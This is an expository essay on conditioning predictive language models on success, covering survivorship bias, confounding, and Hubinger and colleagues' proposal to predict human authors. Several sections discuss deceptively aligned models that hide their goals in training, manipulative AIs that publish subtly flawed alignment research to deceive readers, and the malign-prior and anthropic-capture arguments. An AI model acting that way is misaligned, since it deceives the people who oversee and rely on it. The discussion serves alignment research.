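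The guarantee applies only to success as the condition defines it. Users who care about a numerical score often count a run as a success if it beats a threshold, which Russo shows can backfire. In Russo's example, one slot machine out of a hundred reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but tend to pay either very little or nearly 1. Conditioning on a moderately high threshold picks out the reliable machine and works better than conditioning on the true objective. But with a threshold of 0.99, a typical volatile machine succeeds about 6% of the time and the reliable one about 1.5%, so conditioning favours the volatile machines. Russo restores the guarantee by labelling each run a success with a probability equal to its score, such as 0.7 for a run that scored 0.7 out of 1. The chance of success then equals the expected score.

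Performance can also drop when one policy learns to pursue several goals. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* explains that the training first pools the actions players took in pursuit of every goal, then reweights them towards each goal. If players with different goals acted differently in the same situation, the pooled behaviour can be worse for each goal than the behaviour of the players pursuing it, and the reweighting may not make up the loss. In an example with two goals, the learned policy did 13% worse than the policies that produced the data. Repeating the procedure can make performance worse each time, and neither more data nor a larger network helps.

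### Success stories

A model conditioned on success can also imitate luck when it writes plans. Suppose that 1,000 people want to get rich. 990 take a gamble that wins 1% of the time, and 10 use a method that works half the time. About ten gamblers and five users of the method succeed, so about two thirds of the success stories describe the gamble, even though the method is fifty times as likely to work.

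Copying one of these stories at random succeeds about 17% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the group as a whole, so Russo's guarantee holds. Copying the most common story means taking the gamble, which succeeds 1% of the time, less often than the group. This matters for language models because users often run them at settings that favour the most probable text.

If the people who failed write nothing, the record contains about fifteen successes and no failures, and a reader cannot use it to tell the gamble from the method. This is survivorship bias, in which the cases that remain after some filter look like the whole. A language model trained only on such a record would have a base distribution already conditioned on success. Real text is less one-sided because people also publish lottery odds and figures on failed businesses, but how much this corrects the balance varies by subject.

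A stricter condition, that two separate people tried the plan and both succeeded, lowers the probability that it was the gamble from 66% to about 4%. This is the same calculation as raising the guidance weight of Frans and colleagues from 1 to 2. This reduction depends on failures being as visible as successes. If hundreds of pairs took the gamble and only the lucky ones wrote about it, the stricter condition would again select lucky gambles.

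The objection has less force when success is a property of the text itself. Russo notes that writing is deterministic, since each new word is added to the ones before it. A proof that passes a checker once will pass again, so there is no luck in the environment to imitate. Conditioning can therefore work well for mathematical proofs and programs that can be tested, but still give bad advice on strategy, where the result depends on what happens after the text is written.

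### Seeing success and bringing it about

Besides luck, a plan can look better than it is because of who tends to follow it. Suppose that half of all charities have wealthy patrons, and that 80% of these hold a gala, compared with 20% of the rest. Charities with patrons reach their target half the time and the others 5% of the time, whether or not they hold a gala. Among charities that hold one, 41% reach their target, compared with 14% of those that don't. Both figures are correct, but a charity without patrons that decides to hold a gala still has only a 5% chance of reaching its target.

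The 41% is evidence about the sort of charity that holds galas. A director needs the probability of success if this charity holds one, which statisticians write as P(success | do(gala)), where "do" marks an intervention. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that economists and reinforcement learning researchers approach this differently because economists work with records of people who chose for reasons that also affected their results, whereas reinforcement learning researchers usually control the program that makes the choices and can vary them at will. To treat recorded choices as causes, one has to assume that the record includes everything that influenced both the choice and the result, which success stories seldom do.

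Asking for the plan behind a success makes this worse, because the condition also changes what the model infers about the planner. In the gala example, 91% of the successful charities have wealthy patrons, so the model mostly predicts the plans of charities that have them. A director can write "we have no wealthy patrons" in the prompt, but can only mention the circumstances they think of.

A related error can build up when a model acts in several steps. For example, a model might learn from doctors' decisions without ever seeing the scans they relied on. If it outputs "operate", partly by chance, it then predicts the next steps as if a scan had shown a tumour. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this a delusion, because the agent mistakes its own action for evidence about the task. They propose treating each action as an intervention once the model has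 produced it, so that the model learns about the task only from the action's effects. This requires a causal model of how the data were generated. They add that the error does not arise where no hidden factor influenced the recorded actions, and that many practical domains may be little affected.

### What asking for expected success would require

A user could instead ask for the plan with the highest expected success. ESPER and dichotomy of control can do something close to this because their data contain failures as well as successes, with many attempts at each kind of behaviour. A language model would have to estimate how often each plan fails, including failures that nobody wrote about, and separate the effect of the plan from the circumstances of the people who chose it. Choosing the plan with the highest estimated success would then require search as well as prediction.

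A more specific prompt can partly fix this. Instead of "this charity raised a million pounds", the condition could be "a trial assigned 400 charities at random to six methods of fundraising, and this one raised the most on average". With random assignment, charities with patrons are no more likely than others to hold galas. Averaging over dozens of charities also leaves much less room for luck, though the winning method probably still owes something to chance. The model is still conditioning on an observation, a report of a trial that somebody could have invented. The prompt also gives the model no new data, so its prediction of which method the report would name is only as good as what it has already learned about the effects of each method.

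That knowledge doesn't extend to plans unlike anything people have tried. Rawat reports a proof that if the recorded behaviour never includes what the best policy would do, no algorithm that learns only from those records can guarantee an improvement on that behaviour. Unsolved problems, such as alignment, have no successful attempts to average.

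## Why some researchers think careful conditioning is the safest way to get capable help

Hubinger and colleagues think a language model could help with problems nobody has solved, where there are no past successes to imitate, by predicting the work of capable people in circumstances that have never occurred. Careful conditioning means choosing those circumstances so that the most probable authors are people rather than AIs. They claim this is safer than the other known methods, but they also list several problems with it that could be fatal.

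### Why prediction may be an easy goal to instil

Training rewards behaviour, and a model can behave well for the wrong reason. Alignment researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal of its own, detects that it is in training, and behaves well so that training doesn't change the goal.

The usual argument for expecting deceptive models is that training favours simple solutions. "Satisfy human preferences" is a complicated goal even for a model that knows a lot about the world, because the model must also encode which facts count as human preferences. A deceptive model can have a very short goal, such as gaining power, and work out what its trainers want to see whenever it needs to. The deceptive model may therefore be simpler.

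Hubinger and colleagues argue that this gap mostly disappears for prediction. Any model that predicts text well needs a detailed picture of the world, whatever its goal, and adding the goal of predicting the next token requires almost nothing more. They also argue that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, scores each prediction separately, so it does not directly reward caring about the distant future, as a deceptive model must. They add that models may take longer to learn that they are in training, because knowing this helps only slightly with predicting text.

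They don't measure either kind of simplicity, and they acknowledge a weakness in their argument. A predictor also needs a rule for which stream of data it is predicting, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", and for what to do when the world changes in ways the data didn't cover. A deceptive model needs no such rule, because it can choose whatever answer serves its goal. Collecting training data in a very simple way would shorten the predictor's rule and reduce this disadvantage. If a deceptive model did emerge, predictions about imaginary worlds would give it good opportunities to deceive, since nobody can check those predictions against real events.

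### Predictors that don't steer, and why not to plan with them

Hubinger and colleagues assume that if training produces a predictor, it will be myopic, meaning that it picks each output because that output is the best prediction, not because it makes later predictions easier. An agent that cared about its long-run accuracy might want to turn the world into a supercomputer for making forecasts. A myopic predictor would describe such a plan only if it was predicting someone who had one. The assumption is harder to defend when a prediction affects its own outcome, a problem that needs separate treatment.

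Hubinger and colleagues reject having a myopic predictor predict the result of each available action and then taking the action with the best predicted result, unless somebody finds a way to read the model's latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is what the model has inferred about the world, as opposed to what it expects the cameras to show. Someone who always chose the action predicted to produce the most happy people could end up with people who only look happy on camera. Comparing more actions makes the problem worse, because it becomes more likely that one of them produces the right picture without the right result.

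They make an exception for predictions of visible ruin. A prediction that the world will look fine after an advanced AI is released is weak evidence, since the AI might control what the cameras show. A prediction of ruin is much more believable, and it might persuade the developers not to release the system. The researchers also think forecasts a few days ahead might be safe enough to help with planning, though still quite risky.

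### Getting plans from predicted people

Since choosing actions by their predicted results is unsafe, Hubinger and colleagues propose asking a predictive model for the most useful things that people might write. They expect text by human authors, even unusual ones, to be fairly safe, but they do not expect the same of text by AIs.

A predictive model can produce long-term plans even if it has no long-term aims. People plan over years, so an accurate prediction of what a capable person writes at the end of a project has to reflect that person's planning. In the charity example, the director would ask for the report that an experienced fundraiser, working for a charity with no wealthy patrons, would write to the board, rather than have the model rank fundraising schemes by forecast income. If the model really is a predictor, whether the advice is well meant depends on the fundraiser it predicts.

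Careful conditioning resembles imitation learning, which trains a model to copy demonstrations by particular people. Hubinger and colleagues grant that imitation has many of the same safety benefits, but they see no reason to expect an imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. A predictor could exceed everyone in its training data by predicting people who don't exist yet, or existing people in better conditions. One of their more modest examples is a model of a single researcher, conditioned on the researcher being well rested and in a good mood. They think researchers differ so much between their best and worst days that a long run of best days would be very useful.

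Whether a model can extrapolate like this is an empirical question. The closest evidence so far is the Decision Transformer's mixed results when users request scores higher than any in its training data.

The main rival is to train the model as an agent that pursues goals itself. Hubinger and colleagues accept that agents will eventually be more capable than any predictor of humans, but they expect the two to perform about equally up to the limit of what people can do. They discuss several costs of predicting people:

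- A predictor spends some of its capacity on details that don't matter, such as which synonym an author would choose. A prompt that fixes the format and tone reduces this.
- Models often do better when they write out their reasoning in steps. A model that predicts a person's reasoning will also divide the problem as a person would, which may not suit the model's own strengths. One could ask for a person who is dividing up the task for an AI, but this puts AIs into the predicted world. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem.
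- An assistant that works by predicting a helpful human will claim to be human when a user asks. They suggest predicting a person who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers, and admit that either patch could backfire by making the condition stranger.

### Patient research

These researchers' most common example is a request for alignment research. Jermyn's post *Conditioning Generative Models* began as an answer to Hubinger, who asked whether further conditions could reveal deception by Alice, the character in the prompt, if her answers looked aligned. Hubinger suggested adding, for example, that DeepMind had developed perfect transparency tools and was offering a prize to deceptive models that admitted their deception. Jermyn worked through several such traps and found that they could miss an Alice who only manipulated people subtly, over a very long time.

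Jermyn's alternative, "patient research", avoids Alice altogether by predicting the work of human researchers with plenty of time. The model is conditioned on a world that bans machine-learning research in 2000 and funds alignment research for two thousand years. The ban makes human authors more probable, and the time and money make their success less surprising. The user can then read the predicted textbook without waiting for it.

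If two thousand years is too short, the most probable world that fits the description may be one where the researchers are confused or somebody built a powerful AI despite the ban. Jermyn suggests sampling several textbooks from worlds with different timescales, budgets and restrictions, comparing them, and checking their proofs outside the model. Jermyn acknowledges that much depends on the model staying accurate under such unusual conditions.

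A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* objected that the model must either simulate thousands of years, which would take an enormous amount of time, or diverge from what would really happen. The commenter added that if the story only primes the model before it writes the textbook, this approach is no safer than asking for the textbook directly.

The first part of the objection is strong. Writing "two thousand years" in a prompt gives the model no extra computation, so the textbook will not contain discoveries the model couldn't otherwise make. Hubinger and colleagues likewise require that the model already have the capability. The second part is weaker, because the story can change which author the model predicts. A textbook by patient human researchers could encourage the reader to do very different things from one by an AI with its own aims, even if the same model predicts both.

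### Why a claimed solution may not be the best attempt

The GPT-3.5 trial used a small version of the same request. With the prefix "ARC Technical Report:", the model produced text claiming a full solution. Hubinger and colleagues say that each sample was their first attempt, so they did not pick the most striking results. But the prefix did not seem to work on the version that OpenAI had not fine-tuned, so the effect may come as much from the fine-tuning as from the model predicting a better author.

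Even a perfect predictor might give a worse answer than the best one it could produce. A model predicting a beginner's next chess move should predict a blunder when a blunder is likely, even if it could find a better move. Likewise, if the author of a report that claims to solve alignment would probably overlook a certain flaw, an accurate prediction of the report contains that flaw, even if the model could have spotted it.

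Adding evidence about the author's skill or the document's reception brings the two closer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a textbook that stays online for several days, does not first appear on 1 April, and attracts detailed technical analysis and signed endorsements from alignment researchers. These details make a joke or a piece of fiction less likely. They also make the full set of observations less probable, which matters if the model could attribute them all to some other cause.

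### Predicting the future or a different present

A user could ask for a post that will appear on the Alignment Forum in 2050, or for one that appears today in a world where research has gone unusually well. A model trained only on past text may never predict text from the future, even though the future seems the natural place to look for better research. To such a model, a page dated 2050 may most probably be fiction by a present-day author.

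Hubinger and colleagues conclude, with little confidence, that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. It used "today" to mean the present even when they had told it to write from a later date. They also gave one version newspaper extracts with different dates and asked whether they were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted an article about success in the midterm elections for years without midterms, and one about snow in New York in July. The model was not weighing dates very carefully, so these tests are weak evidence about what a more capable model would do.

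One proposed way to train a model to predict the future is to train it on documents in the order people wrote them, so that it is always predicting text later than anything it has seen. But it would mostly practice predicting a very short time ahead, which might not prepare it to predict decades ahead.

The second uses training documents labelled with dates and web addresses, which let a user request a page from a reliable site with a future date. Developers would have to keep these labels as accurate as possible throughout training and make that clear to the model, because a model that has learned that labels can be false may treat the future date as false. A false label in a later prompt should do no harm if none appeared in training. If the labels appear at random points in the training text, the user can also have the model fill one in to see what date and source it assigns to the text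 so far.

When a model predicts the present, users can only get things that could plausibly happen now. If no one alive could do a task at a superhuman level, the model will not predict anyone doing it, whatever its own abilities. Conditioning on an extraordinary result in the present can also lead the model to an extraordinary explanation. Predicting the future has a different risk, because the real future may contain powerful AIs whose writing is unsafe to read. Hubinger and colleagues don't settle on either option. Filtering out training data that makes the desired condition look implausible could partly help, although the model might then learn to predict the filter.

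### The max human level

The method has a limit, however well the user writes the condition. Hubinger and colleagues put it at the most that any group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years, and call this the max human level. If a text is beyond anything a human society could produce, a good predictor will predict that an AI wrote it, and the user loses the reason for trusting the output. They therefore say that the method does not scale indefinitely. They hope that the first language models powerful enough to transform the world will be below this level, and that people can use them to work out how to align later models.

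The ceiling is higher than ordinary comparisons between AI and people suggest. By 2026, AI systems outperformed individual experts at a number of tasks, but a system can beat every individual and still be below what a well-funded team could do in five years. A proof that a model finds in an hour may also be below the ceiling, if people could have found it in a year. Chess programs, however, are far above the ceiling, and Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong game now most likely comes from a program. One system can therefore be above the ceiling for some tasks and below it for others. For research, nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is, because nobody has given the best possible team perfect conditions for five years and seen what it produced. The patient-research world gives people two thousand years, far more than the five in the definition.

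### Asking for no more than the model can do

Even below the ceiling, Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking for as much as possible. They recommend keeping requests on what they call the capability elicitation frontier, the line between what a model can and can't do at a given stage. A request beyond the frontier may still get the model's best work, but the result is no better and the risk is higher, because a more impressive document is more likely to have been written by an AI.

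One can find the frontier by listing conditions from most to least probable, measuring the quality of the output for each, and stopping when the quality stops rising. Suppose a user asks for research notes by a good student, an established researcher, a prizewinner, and someone who has solved the whole problem, and outside reviewers score the notes 50, 65, 75 and 75 out of 100. The user should ask for the prizewinner's notes. By the same reasoning, nobody should ask for a full solution to alignment until a model can write one. This method depends on reviewers being able to judge the output, which will be hardest when the research is new.

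Return-conditioned policies suit this procedure because the user sets a numerical target score. Hubinger and colleagues see this as an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, which pushes towards high reward in general. However, a careless user can easily request a score far above anything in the data.

Researchers would use the method gradually, asking early models to help them think of ideas, design experiments and criticise arguments, and making somewhat more ambitious requests of each new model. The people the model predicts also have an easier job than real ones, because they only need to find the answer and write it down, and people in the real world can then carry it out. The weakness is that safety depends on the prompts, and a rival developer with an equally capable model, or a curious employee who wants to know next year's share prices, can easily type a careless one. Hubinger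 and colleagues regard this as one of the greatest difficulties with their approach.

### How the programme has fared

Even in 2022, some supporters of careful conditioning doubted that the conditions it needed would arise. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes two situations in which it would matter. In one, language models remain so far ahead of other kinds of AI that researchers can use a very powerful one to solve alignment directly. The post considers this unlikely, partly because reinforcement learning was also progressing quickly and developers might use it to turn a language model into an optimiser. In the other, weaker models noticeably speed up alignment research by criticising proposals or expanding drafts. The post expects fewer dangers in this case, because the models would work much like those of 2022.

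A critic in the LessWrong discussion *the case for predictive models* argues that the strategy would need certain conditions to beat simply fine-tuning a model with RLHF, which rewards outputs that people rate highly. The critic likes the narrower idea that models may still generalise somewhat as if conditioned after reinforcement learning, and that developers could adjust training to take advantage of this. But the critic does not think this amounts to an overall safety proposal, and finds several other ideas in the work of Hubinger and colleagues dubious or overconfident.

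Hubinger and colleagues would presumably answer the comparison with RLHF by pointing to how well people understand each method. They compare the choice to designing the longest bridge ever built, using a computer simulation that favours steel but models steel less well than concrete. An engineer who distrusts the simulation might sensibly choose concrete. Similarly, they think prediction is easier to reason about than the values that a complicated reinforcement learning process might produce. This is a reason to prefer predictors only if developers can make them useful while keeping them predictors, and they are unsure whether a model is still a predictor after RLHF.

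Hubinger and his coauthors' description of language models has lasted better than their advice on how to use them. In 2026 Anthropic, the AI company where Hubinger works, set out a "persona selection model", in which a language model can be viewed as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. Anthropic does not claim the idea is original and lists Hubinger and his coauthors' work among its sources. But the Assistant is an AI character, and Hubinger and his coauthors had advised against training a model to act as an AI, because it would then be predicting what an AI would do.

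## Why an unlikely success may point to a misaligned author

Hubinger and colleagues want models to predict people because a model asked for outstanding work may otherwise predict the work of a misaligned AI. They think this is how conditioning could threaten humanity's survival. The danger comes from Bayes' rule, which also makes conditioning useful.

Suppose a user conditions on a full solution to the alignment problem appearing within a year. The argument goes as follows.

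1. People are very unlikely to produce such a solution in a year.
2. The document could instead come from a manipulator, an agent inside the predicted world that wrote it to influence whoever reads it.
3. A manipulator is improbable too, so a good predictive model has to weigh one improbable story against another.
4. A powerful manipulator can write a convincing document however hard the real problem is. A harder request makes the human story less probable and leaves the manipulator's about as probable as before.
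5. Past a certain difficulty the manipulator is the more probable author, and an accurate prediction is a text designed to mislead.

A model can predict what a malign superintelligence would write without being superintelligent or having goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and they think hundreds of such people could be an existential risk. The model doesn't need examples of such an AI in its training data if it understands, as people already understand, that one could exist and might publish such a document. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict malign superintelligences before any exist.

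The comparison does not show how much harm an imitation can do. A weak model's imitation of a manipulative research paper may contain mistakes that an expert would notice, so the danger should grow as models get better at writing persuasive, technically sound text.

### Good work as evidence of an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues infer that a strong chess game in 2022 was most likely played by a program. The same inference would have been wrong in 1990, because the set of possible players was different and the most likely ones were exceptional humans. The example doesn't show that the AI is dangerous, since a chess program isn't trying to influence whoever reads the moves.

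A strong mathematical proof from 2026 is a less clear case, because either a mathematician or an AI system could have written it. Suppose AI systems write 5% of the papers in some field, and a proof of a certain strength appears in one in ten of their papers and one in a hundred of the papers by people. AI systems then wrote about a third of the proofs that strong. If one author posted dozens of them in a week, that author would almost certainly be an AI. Conditioning on a strong proof to get a brilliant mathematician can therefore lead the model to predict an AI author instead, and the strength at which this happens falls as AI systems improve.

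The amount of AI-written text also matters. The more there is, the more likely it is that an AI wrote any given document, before one considers its quality. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text written or edited by AI, compared with almost none before 2022. The researchers ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million archived pages and corrected for estimated rates of false positives and false negatives, partly using pages archived before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

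AI text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues estimated that it made up 11.6% of pages on the few hundred most central domains, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The share was 27.5% on the least central domains, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. They also found less AI text on government and university domains than on commercial ones.

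Estimates for narrower collections vary widely. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of American newspaper articles from summer 2025. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a classifier labelled 42.7% of the references ChatGPT gave in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) collects older estimates of about 40% for contributions to Medium and Quora, over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles and about 2.5% for Reddit posts up to mid-2024. These studies used different detectors, which may explain part of the variation.

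None of these figures estimates the number of manipulators. Most AI text on a roofer's website is presumably there because the roofer wanted text for the site. To estimate the number of manipulators, one also needs the probability that an AI author has goals of its own and wrote the document to pursue them. Hubinger and colleagues treat AI text as unsafe in general because future systems may be misaligned, which makes sense as a precaution but goes further than the web data can support.

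They also give an example of a model apparently guessing who wrote the text it is producing. GPT-3.5 wrote a short article called "The future of AI" and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author right after the title, it gave the name Sophia instead. The article's style may have changed the model's guess, but fine-tuning may also have made this version more likely to describe itself as an AI.

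### The calculation

Bayes' rule shows how large the manipulator's share is. Let m be the baseline probability of a manipulator, which is the probability the model gives to such an agent existing before any condition. Let s be the chance that the manipulator, if it exists, would fake the observation the user conditions on. Let h be the chance that people would produce that observation if there were no manipulator. Then

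P(manipulator | observation) = m·s / (m·s + (1 − m)·h)

The numerator is the probability that a manipulator exists and fakes the observation. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that no manipulator exists and people succeed. If m is one in 10,000, the manipulator's share is as follows.

| Chance that people succeed (h) | Manipulator certain to fake it (s = 1) | Manipulator fakes it one time in 1,000 (s = 0.001) |
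|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 9% |

The two explanations are equally probable when h is about m × s. Hubinger and colleagues call the baseline a floor, because we should expect any less probable condition to produce the manipulator's output. They assume that s is close to 1, and note that a smaller s lowers the floor accordingly. Conditions just above the floor aren't safe either. If people are ten times as likely as the manipulator to have produced the observation, the probability that the manipulator produced it is still about 9%. If they are a hundred times as likely, it is about 1%.

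The formula leaves out people who are wrong or joking. If the only observation is a document that claims to solve alignment, an overconfident author is much more probable than a manipulator or someone with a real solution. Suppose a mistaken or joking human would produce the document with a probability of 1 in 100, while m × s and h are both 1 in 10,000. The manipulator's share falls from 50% to about 1%, and the mistaken or joking humans get 98%. The user gets a bad paper, which is usually not dangerous. Adding checks and expert endorsements to the condition makes ordinary mistakes less likely, but if a manipulator could fake those too, its share rises back towards 50%.

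Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model could also infer other differences in the world that make the success less surprising than the user expects, such as alignment research having started earlier or gone better. This would raise h and limit how improbable the human explanation can get. The user would then be reading a prediction about a world with better researchers, as intended.

### Would a manipulator fake this document?

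The value of s differs by a factor of a thousand between the two columns of the table, and the manipulator's share changes by about the same factor whenever that share is small. Much of the disagreement over the argument is about how large s is.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that this probability is high because a future misaligned superintelligence could easily influence people who query predictive models. It would only have to publish alignment research that would mislead those people if a model predicted it. If it knew which observations they would condition on, it could probably make the world match them. Not every misaligned AI would want to do this, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that the danger exists as long as some would and the model knows it.

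For that plan to work, however, the manipulator has to care about readers outside its own world, who only read a prediction of what it wrote. It also has to guess what they will ask for and consider the plan worth carrying out. If each of these three conditions has a one in ten chance of holding, s is one in a thousand. But the prompts aren't hard to guess. "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" is a published example, and people with powerful predictive models would be likely to try something like it.

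A manipulative AI that hasn't yet taken control of its world might also publish a subtly flawed solution so that the people around it build unsafe systems. It wouldn't need to know or care about anyone querying a model, but a user who followed the predicted document would make the same mistake as its intended readers. This scenario assumes nothing unusual about what AIs want, so it is the better reason to doubt that s is tiny. But the AI must be able to deceive the experts in its world, so the scenario applies less to requests whose answers experts can easily check.

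### Whose estimate of the baseline counts

Because m and h are the model's probabilities, a condition could fall below the floor without the user noticing. The user may think it fairly plausible while a model with more information about politics or technology gives it a probability near zero. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a user asking about the future could first get the model's probabilities for the relevant events, but they expect this to be much harder for conditions about an imaginary present.

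They also think the baseline could be high by the time predictive models are powerful enough to be useful. Uncertainty about what other AI companies are doing might be enough to make it high, because the model would assign some probability to one of them having secretly built something dangerous. The 24% estimate for AI text doesn't settle whether the baseline is high, because m only covers agents able to fake everything the user conditions on. A program that writes advertising copy can't arrange endorsements from a group of well-known researchers or control what newspapers report.

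### Why the distant future is worse

A user might avoid improbable successes by asking about a later date, when people will have had more time. This raises h, but it also raises m, because powerful AIs are more likely to exist by then. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the later the date, the less improbable a condition has to be before the model attributes it to a deceptive AI.

The balance depends on which probability grows faster. The invented numbers below give the manipulator's share for a solution to alignment at three dates.

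| Years ahead | People have solved it (h) | A manipulator exists (m) | Share if s = 1 | Share if s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 5% | 2% | 29% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 40% | 50% | 71% | 2.4% |

With these numbers, the ten-year request is the safest. A solution within a year is so unlikely that even a small baseline chance of a manipulator is significant by comparison, and in fifty years manipulators have become common. Other numbers would give a different safest date, but asking for a solution sooner isn't automatically safer, because it can also make the success more surprising. The simplest way to raise h is not to require a success at all. If a user only asks what researchers will have written in five years, h is close to 1 and the manipulator's share is roughly m × s.

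A further problem is that the safety of the predictions depends on how likely misaligned AIs really are. If they are unlikely to exist in the coming decades, predictions of those decades are fairly safe, but people would probably have been safe without the predictions. If misaligned AIs are likely to exist, the predictions are dangerous just when people most need help. Hubinger and colleagues write that "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe", and infer that conditioning does nothing to reduce the overall risk unless it also deals with this problem.

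That inference is a little too strong if s is low. In the last row of the table, the model assigns a 50% probability to a future with a manipulator, yet with s at 0.01 it still assigns about 98% probability to the solution coming from people. Predictions could then help in futures that would otherwise be dangerous. When s is close to 1, the inference holds, and the user has to condition on a world with better prospects than the real one, which may not work.

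### A model that suspects a simulation

Hubinger and colleagues also consider a manipulator outside the world the model predicts, which creates the model's data by running a simulation. If the model's predictions assumed this, they might include a sudden change made by whoever is running the simulation. A future misaligned AI could steer the predictions by running many such simulations. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture, after anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from one's own existence and situation.

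The belief could have two sources. The model might consider a simulation probable from the start, in which case no prompt would change that. Or an improbable condition might raise the probability it assigns to a simulation. If a user conditions on a random number generator producing a very convenient result, for example, one explanation is that somebody running a simulation arranged it. The probability of a simulation is then another floor beneath the user's requests, like m, but changing the date or events in the prompt doesn't lower it, because anything the user conditions on could also happen in a simulation.

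How serious this is depends on the model's rule for which stream of data it is predicting. If the rule picks out particular real websites, the model would never predict what a simulated website shows. If it allows any process that could have produced the data, it includes simulations. Hubinger and colleagues hope that training won't favour using capacity on simulations, since considering them doesn't improve predictions, but they say a very general search for explanations would include them anyway. They do not expect conditioning to solve the problem.

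### The malign prior

This worry has an older and more extreme form, which Paul Christiano set out in a 2016 blog post. It concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised way to assign probabilities to any string of data. One considers every computer program that prints the string, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and adds up the weights:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that print x

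Predicting what comes next means comparing the totals for the possible continuations. Short programs count most, however long they take to run. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, because there is no general way to tell which programs will eventually stop.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the problem with the example of predicting what a person will type. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning. This may take less code because the starting conditions are simpler, but the program then needs a long instruction for finding the person's keyboard. A third program could simulate a different, simpler universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and write out what the person types. If that program is the shortest, the prediction comes from beings with their own goals, who can predict correctly for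 a long time and then change the output when it matters to them.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules and can produce very complex behaviour. The rules, a starting pattern and an instruction for reading the output might take about 16 bytes. Describing a real situation in which somebody uses the prior for an important decision would take at least a million bytes. So requiring a universe to contain intelligent beings adds very little to the length of any program that fits the data.

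The beings also don't need to predict everything. They can concentrate on universes where somebody uses a version of the prior that favours the beings' own world. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes are like this. Within those, the beings can concentrate on perhaps one decision in a thousand. This could multiply their weight by between a billion and a trillion, as much as shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. The conclusion that the beings control a substantial part of the prior depends on these guesses.

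### Objections to the malign prior

*Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* argues that the beings couldn't know how to influence the output, because nothing in the program's working memory, where they live, shows what the program prints. For every program that prints a 1 in a certain state, another of equal length prints a 0 in the same state. At most, the beings might infer that the output has matched somebody's data so far, since otherwise nobody would still be running their world. Their best policy is then to change nothing.

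Christiano answered in the comments that the beings could try many possible outputs at once, for example by running experiments at energies never seen before, arranging matter in star-sized clumps, or building enormous numbers of cameras. Most of these would have no effect, but an ordinary camera on Earth is also an arbitrary place to read data from. He thinks the output rules that a deliberate civilisation could control greatly outnumber those that happen to read that camera. The disagreement remains because nobody can calculate the fractions that both sides are comparing.

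In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different objection, that beings inside a computer program can't compute the Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They could only reason about a similar, computable method, and influence over that method need not carry over to the Solomonoff prior. If the similar method also runs programs like theirs, they would have to simulate themselves. That simulation would always run slower than they do, so it might never reach the moment they want to influence. And any method that people use in practice has to penalise slow programs, such as ones that simulate universes.

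One reply under the post compares each being to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals will earn the government's trust without creating a copy of the government, and a being could likewise reason about the prior without computing it. The reply adds that a predictor risks relying on something with its own goals whenever its algorithm is less efficient than it could be, which is true of most algorithms people build.

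Others have moved towards the argument without fully accepting it. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, notes that Solomonoff induction does not model itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts, though any real predictor would run on one. Outside agents may be able to exploit this mistake, so Wyeth gives the argument some credence, with many reservations. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that a more general argument can replace this one without relying on the Solomonoff prior.

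### Whether a trained model has such a prior

Unlike a Solomonoff predictor, a language model has a limited number of parameters and does a limited amount of computation for each word. Its predictions depend on what it learned from training data, so the malign prior matters for conditioning only if the model learned something similar.

A reviewer commenting on Xu's post argues that the problem affects any capable predictor that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason about what other universes might contain. The reviewer illustrates this with a story about a being that wakes up in a world where wizards have summoned it to save them. It can explain the physics of that world, but not why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid or a patch of sea. The best explanation it finds is that somebody is simulating the world from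 its point of view, so it tries to please them instead of the wizards. The reviewer argues that neural networks are vulnerable too, and that limiting the running time of programs doesn't remove the danger.

Another commenter replied that people don't reason like this. The commenter said that no argument about simulations would persuade most people to hurt their families, because concrete attachments outweigh remote speculation, and that it is hard to be more than 95% sure of such an argument anyway. The reviewer answered that the confidence could come later if the simulation hypothesis explained exact details of physics that no other theory could. Both positions depend on abilities that nobody has tested in a model, and the point about attachments applies better to agents that have attachments than to a pure predictor.

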